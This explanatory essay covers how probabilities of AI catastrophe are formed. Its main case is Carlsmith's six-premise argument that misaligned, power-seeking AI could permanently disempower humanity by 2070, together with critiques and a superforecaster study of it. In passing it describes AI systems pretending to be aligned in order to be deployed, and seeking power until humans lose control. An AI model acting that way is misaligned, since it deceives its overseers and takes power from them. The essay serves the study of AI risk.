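# Estimates of AI catastrophe: what a model yields and what its author believes

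## Three kinds of number called a probability of AI catastrophe

A probability of AI catastrophe is an estimate, usually a percentage, of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a comparably lasting disaster. Researchers, forecasters and executives of AI companies publish such figures, often calling them "p(doom)". Some break an argument into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Others read the evidence and state a judgement. They may also adjust that judgement for what other well-informed people think, which can move it far from the figure their own reasoning supported. One author can hold several of these numbers at once, sometimes differing by a factor of ten or more, so anyone who uses a figure needs to know which kind it is.

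### Basic terms

A credence is a person's degree of belief that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that a parcel has arrived is unsure whether it has. This is different from having a belief about their own state of mind, as Lennertz accepts in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025).

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. It is usually written P(B|A), "the probability of B given A". It is needed for combining steps, because the probability that A and B are both true is P(A) × P(B|A). If P(A) is 0.8 and P(B|A) is 0.5, the probability of both is 0.4.

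Odds express a probability p as the ratio p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and the evidence multiplies the odds of the claim by that number. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true has a Bayes factor of 2, so it raises odds of 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability, and the shortfall grows as the starting probability rises.

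An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, but a war that killed a billion people would not if civilisation recovered. Because extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, a person's probability of existential catastrophe in a given period cannot be lower than their probability of extinction in that period.

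### One person, three numbers

Suppose a researcher, Ruth, wants to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. She starts with an argument that has three premises and assigns a probability to each. The first is that developers will build AI systems capable of taking control from humans (0.8). The second is that, if they do, some of these systems will seek power that their developers never meant them to have (0.5). The third is that, if both happen, people will fail to stop these systems and the loss of control will be permanent (0.5). Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.2, or 20%. This is a model output, the probability that follows from an explicit argument or calculation once someone has filled in its inputs. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI has the same form, with more premises.

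The 20% is Ruth's probability that all three premises hold. It is also her probability of catastrophe only if her argument covers every way a catastrophe could happen, and she doubts that it does. Her argument leaves out the possibility that a small group of people uses obedient AI systems to seize power permanently. She also wonders whether splitting the question into these particular steps has misled her. Taking all this into account, she puts the probability of catastrophe at 30%.

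That 30% is her independent impression, which is what she would believe from the evidence and arguments alone. Michael Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defined the term as what you would believe "if you weren't updating your beliefs in light of peer disagreement". Aird allows it to include other people's reasons, as far as one knows them, but "not the mere fact that they believe what they believe". If a colleague persuades Ruth with an argument that a misbehaving system would be easy to shut down, her impression should fall, but it should not change if she learns only that the colleague's figure is 5%.

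However, Ruth knows that many people whose judgement she respects give much lower figures. Some are specialists, and others are superforecasters, people selected for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments on short-run questions. She cannot find a mistake in her own reasoning, but she thinks it is more likely that she has made one than that all of them have, so she lowers her estimate to 10%. This is her all-things-considered credence, meaning her final belief after allowing for model error, how similar cases and predictions have turned out, and other people's opinions.

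Ruth's last move, from 30% to 10%, is easier to judge in odds. At 30% her odds are 3 to 7, and at 10% they are 1 to 9, so she has multiplied them by about 0.26. In effect, she has treated the low figures as evidence nearly four times more likely to appear if no catastrophe is coming than if one is. A critic can ask whether that is reasonable, but could not have worked out the 10% from the 20%, because Ruth's doubts about her model raised the number and other people's opinions lowered it.

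### Two questions that come apart

Ruth's three numbers differ in whether she has allowed for error in her model and whether she has given weight to other people's opinions. These are separate adjustments, so the numbers are not simply stages of growing caution. She could have doubted her model without knowing what anyone else thought, or deferred to others without asking whether her argument had the right steps.

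The two questions make four combinations:

| | No weight to others' opinions | Some weight to others' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| **No allowance for model error** | Model output from Ruth's own inputs: 20% | Model output from experts' inputs: 12.5% |
| **Allowance for model error** | Independent impression: 30% | All-things-considered credence: 10% |

People tend to forget the top right cell. Suppose Ruth distrusts her own 0.8 for the first premise and replaces it with 0.5, the median answer from a survey of AI researchers. The product is now 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. This is still a model output, since nobody has yet asked whether the argument leaves anything out, but it already includes the respondents' opinions. If Ruth then averaged it with the same researchers' estimates of catastrophe, she would be counting some of their opinions twice.

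An independent impression need not rest on any model. Katja Grace gave an example in *Impression track records* (2017). A friend describes a new project, and it sounds stupid and certain to fail. Several other friends who work on similar projects are excited about it, so the listener concludes that it will probably succeed, though it still looks unexciting. The listener's impression is that the project is unpromising, but their belief, which Grace described as "what you would actually bet on", is that it is promising. The listener reaches both without calculation. Many figures for AI catastrophe are produced the same way, as when someone who has followed the field for years is asked for a probability and says 30%.

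An estimate made without a model has no model error to allow for, but the person making it can still correct for bias. Some people do this before stating an impression, and others do not. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, proposed separate phrases for the two cases. "Independent impression" means a view formed without deferring to others. "It seems to me" means a view formed without deferring to others or trying to correct one's own biases, as when someone feels that human-level AI is very near but suspects that the general excitement has influenced them.

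The question about other people's opinions does not always have a clear yes or no answer either. One reader of Grace's post pointed out that any first estimate already contains beliefs picked up from others on related questions. The same reader described a more confusing case, in which a person thinks 20%, guesses that the other party will say 60%, and reports 40% before the other party has spoken. Nobody works out an estimate of AI risk entirely alone. Ruth learned most of what she knows about AI from other people, but she can still meet the definition by not moving her number merely because of what others believe about the question she is answering.

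### Why "inside view" is ambiguous

Many people who want to mark a figure as provisional call it their "inside view". The phrase comes from the study of forecasting. *Inside vs. outside view*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, illustrates it with a team designing an academic curriculum. A forecaster taking the inside view estimates the time needed from the details of this curriculum and team, while one taking the outside view looks up how long past teams took to design similar curricula. The entry also records a second use, in which the inside view is whatever a person has concluded through their own reasoning, and the outside view takes into account that other people have reached different conclusions.

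Ruth could therefore use "inside view" for either her 20% or her 30%, and writers have used the term in both senses. Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, used it for a person's own credence before any deference, which for Ruth is 30%. *What's this probability you're reporting?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, begins with an imaginary speaker who assigns 90% to something, hears that this is very confident, and replies that the figure is only an inside view credence according to a model. In that sense, Ruth's inside view would be 20%.

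The LessWrong post also asks whether a probability "according to my model" means anything definite. Some models are deterministic and contain no probabilities. An engineer who uses one and calls a bridge unlikely to collapse may just doubt that the calculations captured everything. Other models include chance, but their probabilities describe randomness in the system, which few people who talk about AI risk have in mind. A third possibility is to average over several models. If nine out of ten models predict an event, one might say 90%, but that figure depends on which models the speaker chose and how much weight each one got. If the speaker chooses and weights them carefully, the result comes close to being their overall belief. Credences have none of these problems, and the post recommends that anyone who reports something else state exactly what it is.

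One reader suggested treating the inside view figure as P(event | the model is correct). That reading suits a premise-based estimate quite well, though it leaves open how likely the event is if the model is incorrect. The post's defender replied that when a person fills an unknown quantity in a model with a guess, the resulting probability is the person's credence about that quantity. In Ruth's case this is true of every input. Her argument supplies the structure, and each of the three numbers in it is her own credence. The 20% is well defined as long as she publishes the premises and inputs with it. Without them, it is as unclear to a reader as "90%, on my inside view".

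Another difficulty is that an independent impression can rest on an outside view in the forecasting sense. Ruth might have reached her 30% partly by asking how often dominant groups in history have lost control to more capable newcomers. She would be using a class of past cases without deferring to anyone. Aird made this point when a reader suggested "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs" as simpler names for the pair.

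Kokotajlo's list of things he had heard people call an inside view included a detailed causal model, any model at all, an intuition that came from imagining the future in detail, and deference to a few trusted people. An independent impression leaves out that deference. Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of AI timelines was on both that list and his list of outside views. He recommended dropping the terms "inside view" and "outside view". Some readers thought this went too far. One reply to *Taboo “Outside View”* defended a real difference between reasoning from mechanisms and reasoning from patterns, and another preferred to ask speakers what they meant. That difference does seem real and is useful for describing an argument, but it doesn't help distinguish Ruth's 20% from her 30%, since she could have reached either number from mechanisms, patterns or both.

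### History of the distinction

The distinction between an impression and a final belief came out of a discussion of conformity. In April 2008, Rolf Nelson commented on *Conformity Questions*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about an experiment that tested whether people would go along with a group's wrong answers. He complained that there was no accepted term for each person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others".

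In *Naming Beliefs*, Hal Finney (2008) took up the complaint on the same blog and asked readers for a name. His example was guessing how many beans are in a jar. Guesses are more accurate on average when people write them down privately than when they call them out one after another, because each spoken guess is influenced by the ones before it. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression", and Anna Salamon was among those who seconded it. Other proposals included "first impression" and "uncorrected impression", and the readers reached no clear agreement.

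In 2009 Salamon and Steve Rayhawk urged LessWrong's users to separate "individual impressions" from "beliefs". They defined impressions more narrowly than Finney had, allowing only evidence that the person had personally verified. According to the EA Forum, Robin Hanson liked the proposal but noted that it is hard to tell who has an impression and who has a belief when one person recently looked a fact up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers doing so long ago. Aird's later wording avoids most of this problem because it depends only on whether a person is deferring, not on whether they checked the facts themselves.

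Little happened until 2017, when Grace published posts that used the distinction, and *Impression track records* asked whether people should keep separate scores for their impressions and their beliefs. A month later, while arguing that people should defer far more than they do, Lewis independently drew the same distinction, calling the two "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". In his example, a person's credence is 0.8 by their own lights and 0.6 once they account for their peers' views. Claire Zabel commented that others already called these impressions and beliefs, and Lewis replied that he had not seen those terms used that way.

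All of these writers were concerned with deference. Model error came up incidentally, in the same comment thread under Lewis's essay. One commenter reported that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, usually contrasted an "inside-view model" with a belief that accounted for both model uncertainty and deference. Commenters then distinguished three things: the model, a private judgement that allows for the model's faults, and a belief that also takes in the views of one's peers. These correspond to Ruth's 20%, 30% and 10%, respectively.

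Aird claimed no originality for the September 2021 post, and wanted a short statement of the terms to link to when reporting an impression or asking someone else for theirs. As an example, Aird gave the independent impression that an unrecoverable dystopia could plausibly be more likely than extinction and deserved more attention than it was getting. Few people who had thought hard about existential risk seemed to agree, so Aird's all-things-considered belief was somewhat closer to the prevailing view.

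## Deriving a probability from a chain of premises

Ruth's 20% came from three invented premises. Joseph Carlsmith used the same method to produce a real estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He split one argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%.

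### The six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to foresee what more power over people would let them do.

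In this argument, an APS system counts as misaligned if problems with its objectives would make it seek power in unintended ways in situations it would meet in use, so a system that would do this only in situations that never arise counts as aligned.

| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability if the premises above are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
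| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some misaligned systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
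| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith drew on other people's forecasts for his own 65% on timelines. Ajeya Cotra's model gave more than 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected artificial general intelligence by about 2038. In a 2017 survey, experts' median probability that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording, but their median for the full automation of labour by the same date was only 3% or 10%. Carlsmith gave these answers little weight because they were so inconsistent. He thought that anyone below about 10% on timelines was "weirdly confident".

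Carlsmith gave an 80% probability to there being incentives to build AI systems with planning and strategic awareness, because these abilities seem necessary, or at least very useful, for many tasks people want AI to do. Developers might also produce them unintentionally by making systems more sophisticated. The other 20% is mostly the chance that collections of specialised systems can do the same work, including tasks that seem to require planning.

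Carlsmith expected perfect alignment to be very hard, because developers choose systems by their measured behaviour and do not directly control or understand the objectives inside them. The premise on alignment difficulty uses a weaker standard, which only requires a system to behave well in the situations it meets, and he found this much harder to judge. Developers can limit both those situations and the system's abilities, and training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The premise also requires misaligned systems to look worth using. Such a system could pretend to be aligned, but only some would have a reason to, and testers would be watching for it. Companies might also knowingly use a system they had doubts about because it was profitable or because a competitor was about to do the same. Carlsmith gave the premise a probability of 40%.

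If the first three premises are true, some people will be able to build dangerous systems and will be tempted to use them. Carlsmith expected the least cautious to go first and put pressure on the rest, so he assigned a 65% probability to high-impact failures. But smaller accidents would probably come first as warnings, the systems might not be capable of so much damage, and companies and governments have good reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

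A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the permanent loss of human control. Failures on that scale could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. They could also keep getting worse, especially if AI was improving quickly or if careful developers could not compete with careless ones. Carlsmith put the probability that such failures would lead to disempowerment at 40%. He had not thought much about the last premise, and he gave it a 5% chance of being false to allow for the possibility that the systems in control would create a good future.

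### Why multiplication works

The rule behind the calculation is the chain rule of probability. For three claims it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B),

and each further claim adds one more factor, conditional on all the claims before it. This extends the formula for two claims. Treating "A and B" as a single claim and applying that formula again brings in C, and so on up to the sixth premise.

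The premises need not be independent. Strong incentives to build APS systems make it more likely that somebody will use a misaligned one, and the 65% for high-impact failures already includes this effect because it is conditional on those incentives existing.

The calculation goes wrong if someone enters a premise's probability without assuming that the earlier premises are true. Suppose Ruth accepts all of Carlsmith's numbers, and a colleague asks her how likely misaligned AI is to cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Ignoring other routes to such damage, she should say 13.5%, since the first three premises might be false. If she then replaces Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise with 13.5%, she counts her doubts about the first three twice, and the final product drops to 1.1%.

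### What kind of number the 5% is

The 5% is a model output that anyone can reproduce from the six inputs, but Carlsmith took other people's opinions into account when he chose those inputs. The timelines premise draws partly on expert forecasts, and he wrote that he had tried to "hazily incorporate" outside-view considerations into the probabilities, including two general doubts. First, the whole scenario felt like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of the future of this type are usually wrong. Second, he mostly discussed AI risk with friends and colleagues who were unusually worried about it, which could have distorted his thinking.

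Carlsmith did not say how much he had changed any of the numbers, so nobody can undo the adjustment. A reader who lowers the 5% because detailed stories about the future tend to be wrong may be repeating a correction that Carlsmith already made. The closest match among Ruth's figures is the 12.5% she got by using survey respondents' opinion in her own argument.

The 5% also covers less than its usual description suggests. Like Ruth's 20%, it excludes catastrophes in which some of the premises are false. For example, scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or systems too limited to count as APS might seek power. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, raising the figure to 6% or 7%, though he called this adjustment "especially unprincipled". Even the higher figure excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people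 or misaligned systems do the damage without seeking power, as well as any catastrophe after 2070.

For this reason Carlsmith describes estimates based on the six premises as lower bounds. Such an estimate is a lower bound only for someone who accepts its inputs. A reader who assigns 10% to disempowerment and accepts the other inputs gets a product of 1.3%, and could reasonably put the total risk well below 5%.

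### How far the inputs can move the answer

When Carlsmith entered low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The inputs do not have to be extreme to produce this range. Six equal inputs of 46% give a product of 1%, six of 61% give 5%, and six of 86% give 40%.

Carlsmith also tried drawing the inputs at random from ranges of values, which gave a narrower spread because independent draws are seldom all high or all low. He warned that this method misses some correlations. Someone who is too optimistic about alignment may also be too optimistic about how well people would respond to a disaster, and then the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

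Even Carlsmith's central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Those are odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, which differ by a factor of 11. The difference between his 5% and another author's 8% therefore means little.

Some premises can raise the final probability much more than others. Setting the last premise to 100% raises it from 5.1% to 5.4%. Setting either alignment difficulty or disempowerment to 100% raises it to 12.8%, and setting both to 100% raises it to 32%. A critic who accepts the structure but thinks the risk is above 16% must disagree with at least one of Carlsmith's 40% figures for those two premises, because the product is only 16% even if the other four are certain.

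In an appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument to see whether its length or wording had affected the result, partly out of concern that a long list of premises might push the answer down. The shortest version has three premises, with probabilities of 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for everything that follows. The 35% is lower than the original 40% because this version does not assume strong incentives. In two further versions, he estimated the probability of avoiding this kind of catastrophe at about 95%, using premises such as a 35% chance that APS systems will not be feasible by 2070.

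All of these versions agree with the original 5%, but Carlsmith had tried to make them consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence for that figure. In the positively worded versions, each number is 100% minus the corresponding negative one, which guarantees the same answer. The three-premise version is slightly inconsistent with the six-premise one. If all six premises are true, the three must be too, so the shorter version should give a probability at least as high, but it gives 4.55% and the longer one gives 5.14%. Both round to 5%, and the gap is tiny compared with Carlsmith's other uncertainties, but an independent check would have had to start from fresh judgements. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias, partly because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

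### When an input goes out of date

The 65% for timelines reflected the evidence available in April 2021. Suppose that APS systems have since become feasible, so that the first premise is certain, and leave the other five numbers alone:

1 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.079.

Assuming such systems will be feasible by 2070, the 5% becomes 7.9%, with no change in the estimate of how dangerous they would be. Anyone who still quotes the 5% is allowing for a 35% chance that the systems will not be feasible by then.

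Someone who held the original estimate could have predicted this. They thought there was a 65% chance that the figure would eventually rise to 7.9% and a 35% chance that the risk would disappear, which gives a weighted average of 5.1%. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains the pattern with an example from Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8%. They know that if there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If they get that far and see no sign, their risk rises to 10%, as they should have expected.

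Updating only the first premise would be a mistake in practice. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty took into account that 50 years is a long time to make progress. If APS systems arrived decades before 2070, there would be reason to raise the 40% because researchers had much less time, but also to lower it if they had found alignment easier than expected, as they might have. The later probabilities assume only that APS systems become feasible at some point before 2070, whereas someone who learns that they have arrived also learns when, how and in whose hands. The 7.9% comes from changing one input to the old model, and a current estimate requires reconsidering all six.

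### The revision to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate was now above 10%. *Predictable updating about AI risk* explains why. He had given the timelines premise 65%, so his original 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if APS systems were developed. That meant being about 92% sure of avoiding existential catastrophe when faced with machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, and he realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that.

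Carlsmith's reason was a judgement about the situation as a whole, and he did not explain why any particular premise's number had been too low. In the essay, he also considered whether he had received enough worrying evidence to justify such a large change. A person with consistent beliefs should never think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double. If Carlsmith had been 60% sure in 2021 that his 5% would reach 10%, his expected future credence would have been at least 6%, so he should already have raised his estimate to match it. He thought the evidence might have justified the change, but also that he might simply have been wrong in 2021.

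Neither the note nor *Predictable updating about AI risk* gives revised premise numbers, and the report still shows the original six. *AI probability trees*, a summary posted on LessWrong, also lists the original numbers but notes that Carlsmith no longer fully endorses them.

If the first two premises, on timelines and incentives, were certain and the others unchanged, the product would be 9.9%. More confidence in those two therefore cannot explain the whole revision. Carlsmith must also have raised the probability of at least one later premise, or given more weight to catastrophes that the six premises do not cover, but outsiders cannot tell which.

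Readers can recalculate the old figure of 5% after replacing any inputs they disagree with, but they can only accept or reject the new figure of "above 10%". They also cannot tell from the note how much other people's opinions influenced the new figure, so they do not know whether it is an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks in 2022, list a figure of about 14% next to Carlsmith's name in a table comparing the tournament's results with other forecasts. A footnote shows that this figure is the product of the probabilities of the first four original premises, which gives a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI causes over a trillion dollars of damage. It is easy to mistake for Carlsmith's revised estimate of existential catastrophe, which he said was above 10%, but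 the table still gives that probability as 5%.

The 14% also fits its own row poorly, because the row is about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Misaligned AI could easily do a trillion dollars of damage without causing deaths on that scale. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and the pandemic killed far less than a tenth of the world's population.

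Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (October 2023) compares superforecasters' answers with his own. He used his original six numbers and 5% estimate, although he had since more than doubled that estimate. He reported becoming somewhat more sceptical of his own view of the risk but gave no new figure, so his latest published estimate appears to be the "above 10%" of May 2022.

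## Checking the product against a direct judgement

An author who has multiplied the probabilities of a set of premises can check the result by picturing the whole scenario and judging how likely it is. Both methods estimate the probability of the same event, so a person with consistent beliefs would get the same number from each. If the two numbers are far apart, at least one is wrong, and the author can recheck the premises to find out why.

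The product and the direct judgement have to be about the same event. Ruth's 20% covers only scenarios in which all three of her premises hold. If her direct judgement also covers a small group seizing power with obedient AI, some of the difference between the two numbers will come from including that scenario. She should also make the direct judgement before she multiplies, because if she sees the 20% first, she will probably settle on a number close to it.

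Suppose Ruth judges the scenario directly at 25%. If she keeps 0.8 and 0.5 for the first two premises, the third has to rise from 0.5 to 0.625 to match. She can imagine a world in which powerful systems exist and some are already seeking power, and ask whether people would fail to stop them 62.5% of the time. If that seems right, her original 0.5 was too low. If 0.5 still seems right and she finds no fault with the other inputs, she should lower her direct judgement.

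### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that long lists of premises push estimates down, and he calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he helped create, describes someone who lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get a small number. The objection is that a person can get a small number this way for almost any claim, including claims that turn out to be true.

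Arbital's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him at most a 50% chance at each and estimated his overall chance at about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chances at 75%. Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August and criticises only the probabilities for the late stages. Replacing those with the markets' 75% for the last two stages together, while keeping 50% for each of the first four, raises the August forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%, which is still low.

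Silver certainly knew that the probabilities had to be conditional. Arbital's explanation is that people who only imagine a surprising event change their minds much less than people who see it happen. This matters most when the premises share a cause. Suppose a disaster requires six steps, and Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that governments are competent. If they are, each step has an independent 20% chance of happening, and if they aren't, the chance is 80%. Before anything happens, each step looks 50% likely, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6%. But the first step is four times as likely under incompetent governments, so if it happens, Ruth's probability of incompetence should rise from 50% to 80%. The second step is then 68% likely, and if the first five steps all happen, the sixth is almost 80% likely. The correct product is 13%, more than eight times the naive one.

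People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%. Six premises at 90% each give a product of 53%, and six at 75% give 18%, even though someone who assigns 75% to every premise considers each one probably true. Someone who is 95% confident in each of the six but writes 90% to avoid sounding overconfident lowers the product from 74% to 53%. According to Arbital, people who have read research on overconfidence are especially prone to this, because they have learned to distrust high probabilities.

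Nate Soares, then head of the same institute as Yudkowsky, applied this criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method. This is hard to establish from the inputs, which ranged from 40% to 95%. Carlsmith's three-premise version also gave about 5%, whereas Soares's theory predicts a higher figure for a shorter list. But this is weaker evidence against the theory because Carlsmith had tried to make his versions agree.

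Soares also tested himself, first with the three-premise version. He chose 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that six premises would give him a lower number, quickly filled them in as 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, and got 69%. Because he was certain of the premises on incentives and catastrophe, the two versions described practically the same event and should have agreed. Splitting the question lowered his estimate by eight percentage points even though he was watching for the effect. He thought both figures were too low.

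Another part of the fallacy is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. A direct judgement of the same event will not reveal this mistake, because it also leaves out routes that skip a stage. To find them, an author has to ask separately how likely the outcome is if some premise is false.

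Soares suggested another check, listing the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith had restated his argument in terms of survival, but in his version humanity survives if any one of the premises for catastrophe fails, so moderate probabilities push survival towards 63 in 64. Soares suggested that survival might instead require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. For illustration, he gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which make survival only 22.5% likely. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, since a less competent research community could still solve an easy problem. Soares's list therefore has the same weakness as a list of steps to catastrophe. Someone who fills in both kinds of list can at least check whether their probabilities of catastrophe and survival add up to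 100%.

### What a direct guess can hide

Yudkowsky calls the method "a doomed methodology" and recommends abandoning it. One of his examples was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics is to work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every probability conditional on nothing earlier in the list having gone wrong, and that he knew of no other route to revival that would change the answer much. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the total had passed a threshold he set in advance, so he had no reason to pad the list with obstacles.

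Kaufman conceded two of the difficulties. He agreed that it is hard to imagine several earlier steps vividly enough to reason as if they had happened, and that the many entries for "other" problems in his first version together gave a 75% chance of failure. He still thought that listing the steps was better than guessing at a large, uncertain question, partly because it counters people's tendency to expect plans to go smoothly.

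Kaufman's evidence was that businesses estimate sales by multiplying rates, such as the share of visitors who open a page, the share who then create an account and the share of those who pay. He said that such estimates do much better than guesses at the overall rate. However, a business can usually measure each rate or borrow one from a similar product, while nobody has data on how often misaligned AI systems go from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent control. The example shows that multiplication works with good inputs, which Yudkowsky can accept, but it gives little reason to think that people can supply such inputs for AI.

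Carlsmith's defence was that some claims do require many things to happen. His example was the prediction that on New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone judging this should consider each part, because a direct guess could easily overlook how much the prediction requires. A vivid story can even seem more probable than one of its parts, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith concluded that an author has to work out how many separate claims an argument really contains. He thought his own contained at least about three: that the AI systems arrive, that aligning them is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it and lose everything as a result. Reasonable people can doubt any of these for different reasons.

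He also suggested that when a common cause links several premises, the author should make that cause a premise. In the example about governments, Ruth could begin with "governments are incompetent" at 50% and, given that premise, assign 80% to each of the six steps. The product is 13%, and she no longer has to revise her opinion of governments at every step. The case where governments are competent adds almost nothing, since each step then has a 20% chance and all six together are extremely unlikely.

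The argument that the method gives systematically low answers is mostly theoretical. Silver's forecast concerns a single event, and nobody yet knows whether cryonics works. Settling the question would take more examples of the method succeeding or failing, which Kaufman asked readers to provide. Until then, an author can calculate the product, estimate the probability directly, and try to explain the difference.

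### The Good Judgment study

Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, ran a large test of Carlsmith's premises in 2022 and 2023. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, supported it with a $231,000 contract. The participants included superforecasters whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts and others it classed as non-experts. They read the report and first answered a survey on their own. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could work as a team and challenge one another, and other superforecasters added forecasts. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

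| Premise | Final median | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

The group was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and its medians for them multiply to about twice his figure. Its medians for the other three multiply to 0.5%, against about 25% for Carlsmith. So almost all the disagreement is about what happens after people have built AI systems that are hard to align. Whether Carlsmith should have moved his estimates towards the group's is a separate question about deference.

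The forecasters also directly estimated the probability that all six premises would hold, and their median was 1%, about five times the product in the table. This gap could reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but medians can also produce such a gap when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose that three people consider two premises. Ann gives them 20% and 90%, Raj gives them 90% and 20%, and Tom gives both 20%. Their products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

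The product of the medians can also be higher than the median product. If Tom gives both premises 90%, the median product is still 18%, but the product of the medians is 81%. Group medians don't record which answers came from the same person, so they cannot show whether individuals were consistent. Someone who wants a group's overall probability should ask each member for one, or multiply each member's own answers before taking the median.

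The survey warned the superforecasters that people might not condition fully on earlier premises or might avoid extreme numbers. It then asked each of them whether the product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly to catastrophe "from worlds where all of 1-6 are true", and in which direction. Carlsmith quotes this question in his summary of the study but does not report how many forecasters saw a significant difference.

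Anyone who quotes the study should check which round a number comes from. The public spreadsheet contains the forecasts that people made alone, and its medians differ from those of May 2023. Carlsmith also corrected a few entries. One forecaster had given two sets of answers for two meanings of "strategic awareness", so he averaged the two sets. Another was listed at 0.01% on several questions where the forecaster's written review had answers like "less than .5%" or no answer.

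In a separate set of questions, the study's superforecasters gave a 6% probability to an existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. This figure is easy to confuse with the 1%, which concerns Carlsmith's six premises, has a deadline of 2070 and does not assume that any particular technology arrives. The 6% allows up to 130 more years for the catastrophe and does not require it to follow his steps.

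The group put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 40%. Multiplying this by 6% gives about 2.4% for AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe by 2200, although this is also a product of medians. The later deadline, the broader event or inconsistency could explain the remaining difference from 1%. The same group had given an 80% probability that APS systems, the kind in Carlsmith's argument, would be feasible by 2070. Carlsmith noted that the definitions differ, so both estimates can be right, but he questioned whether the difference justified so large a gap.

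### The other reviewers' totals

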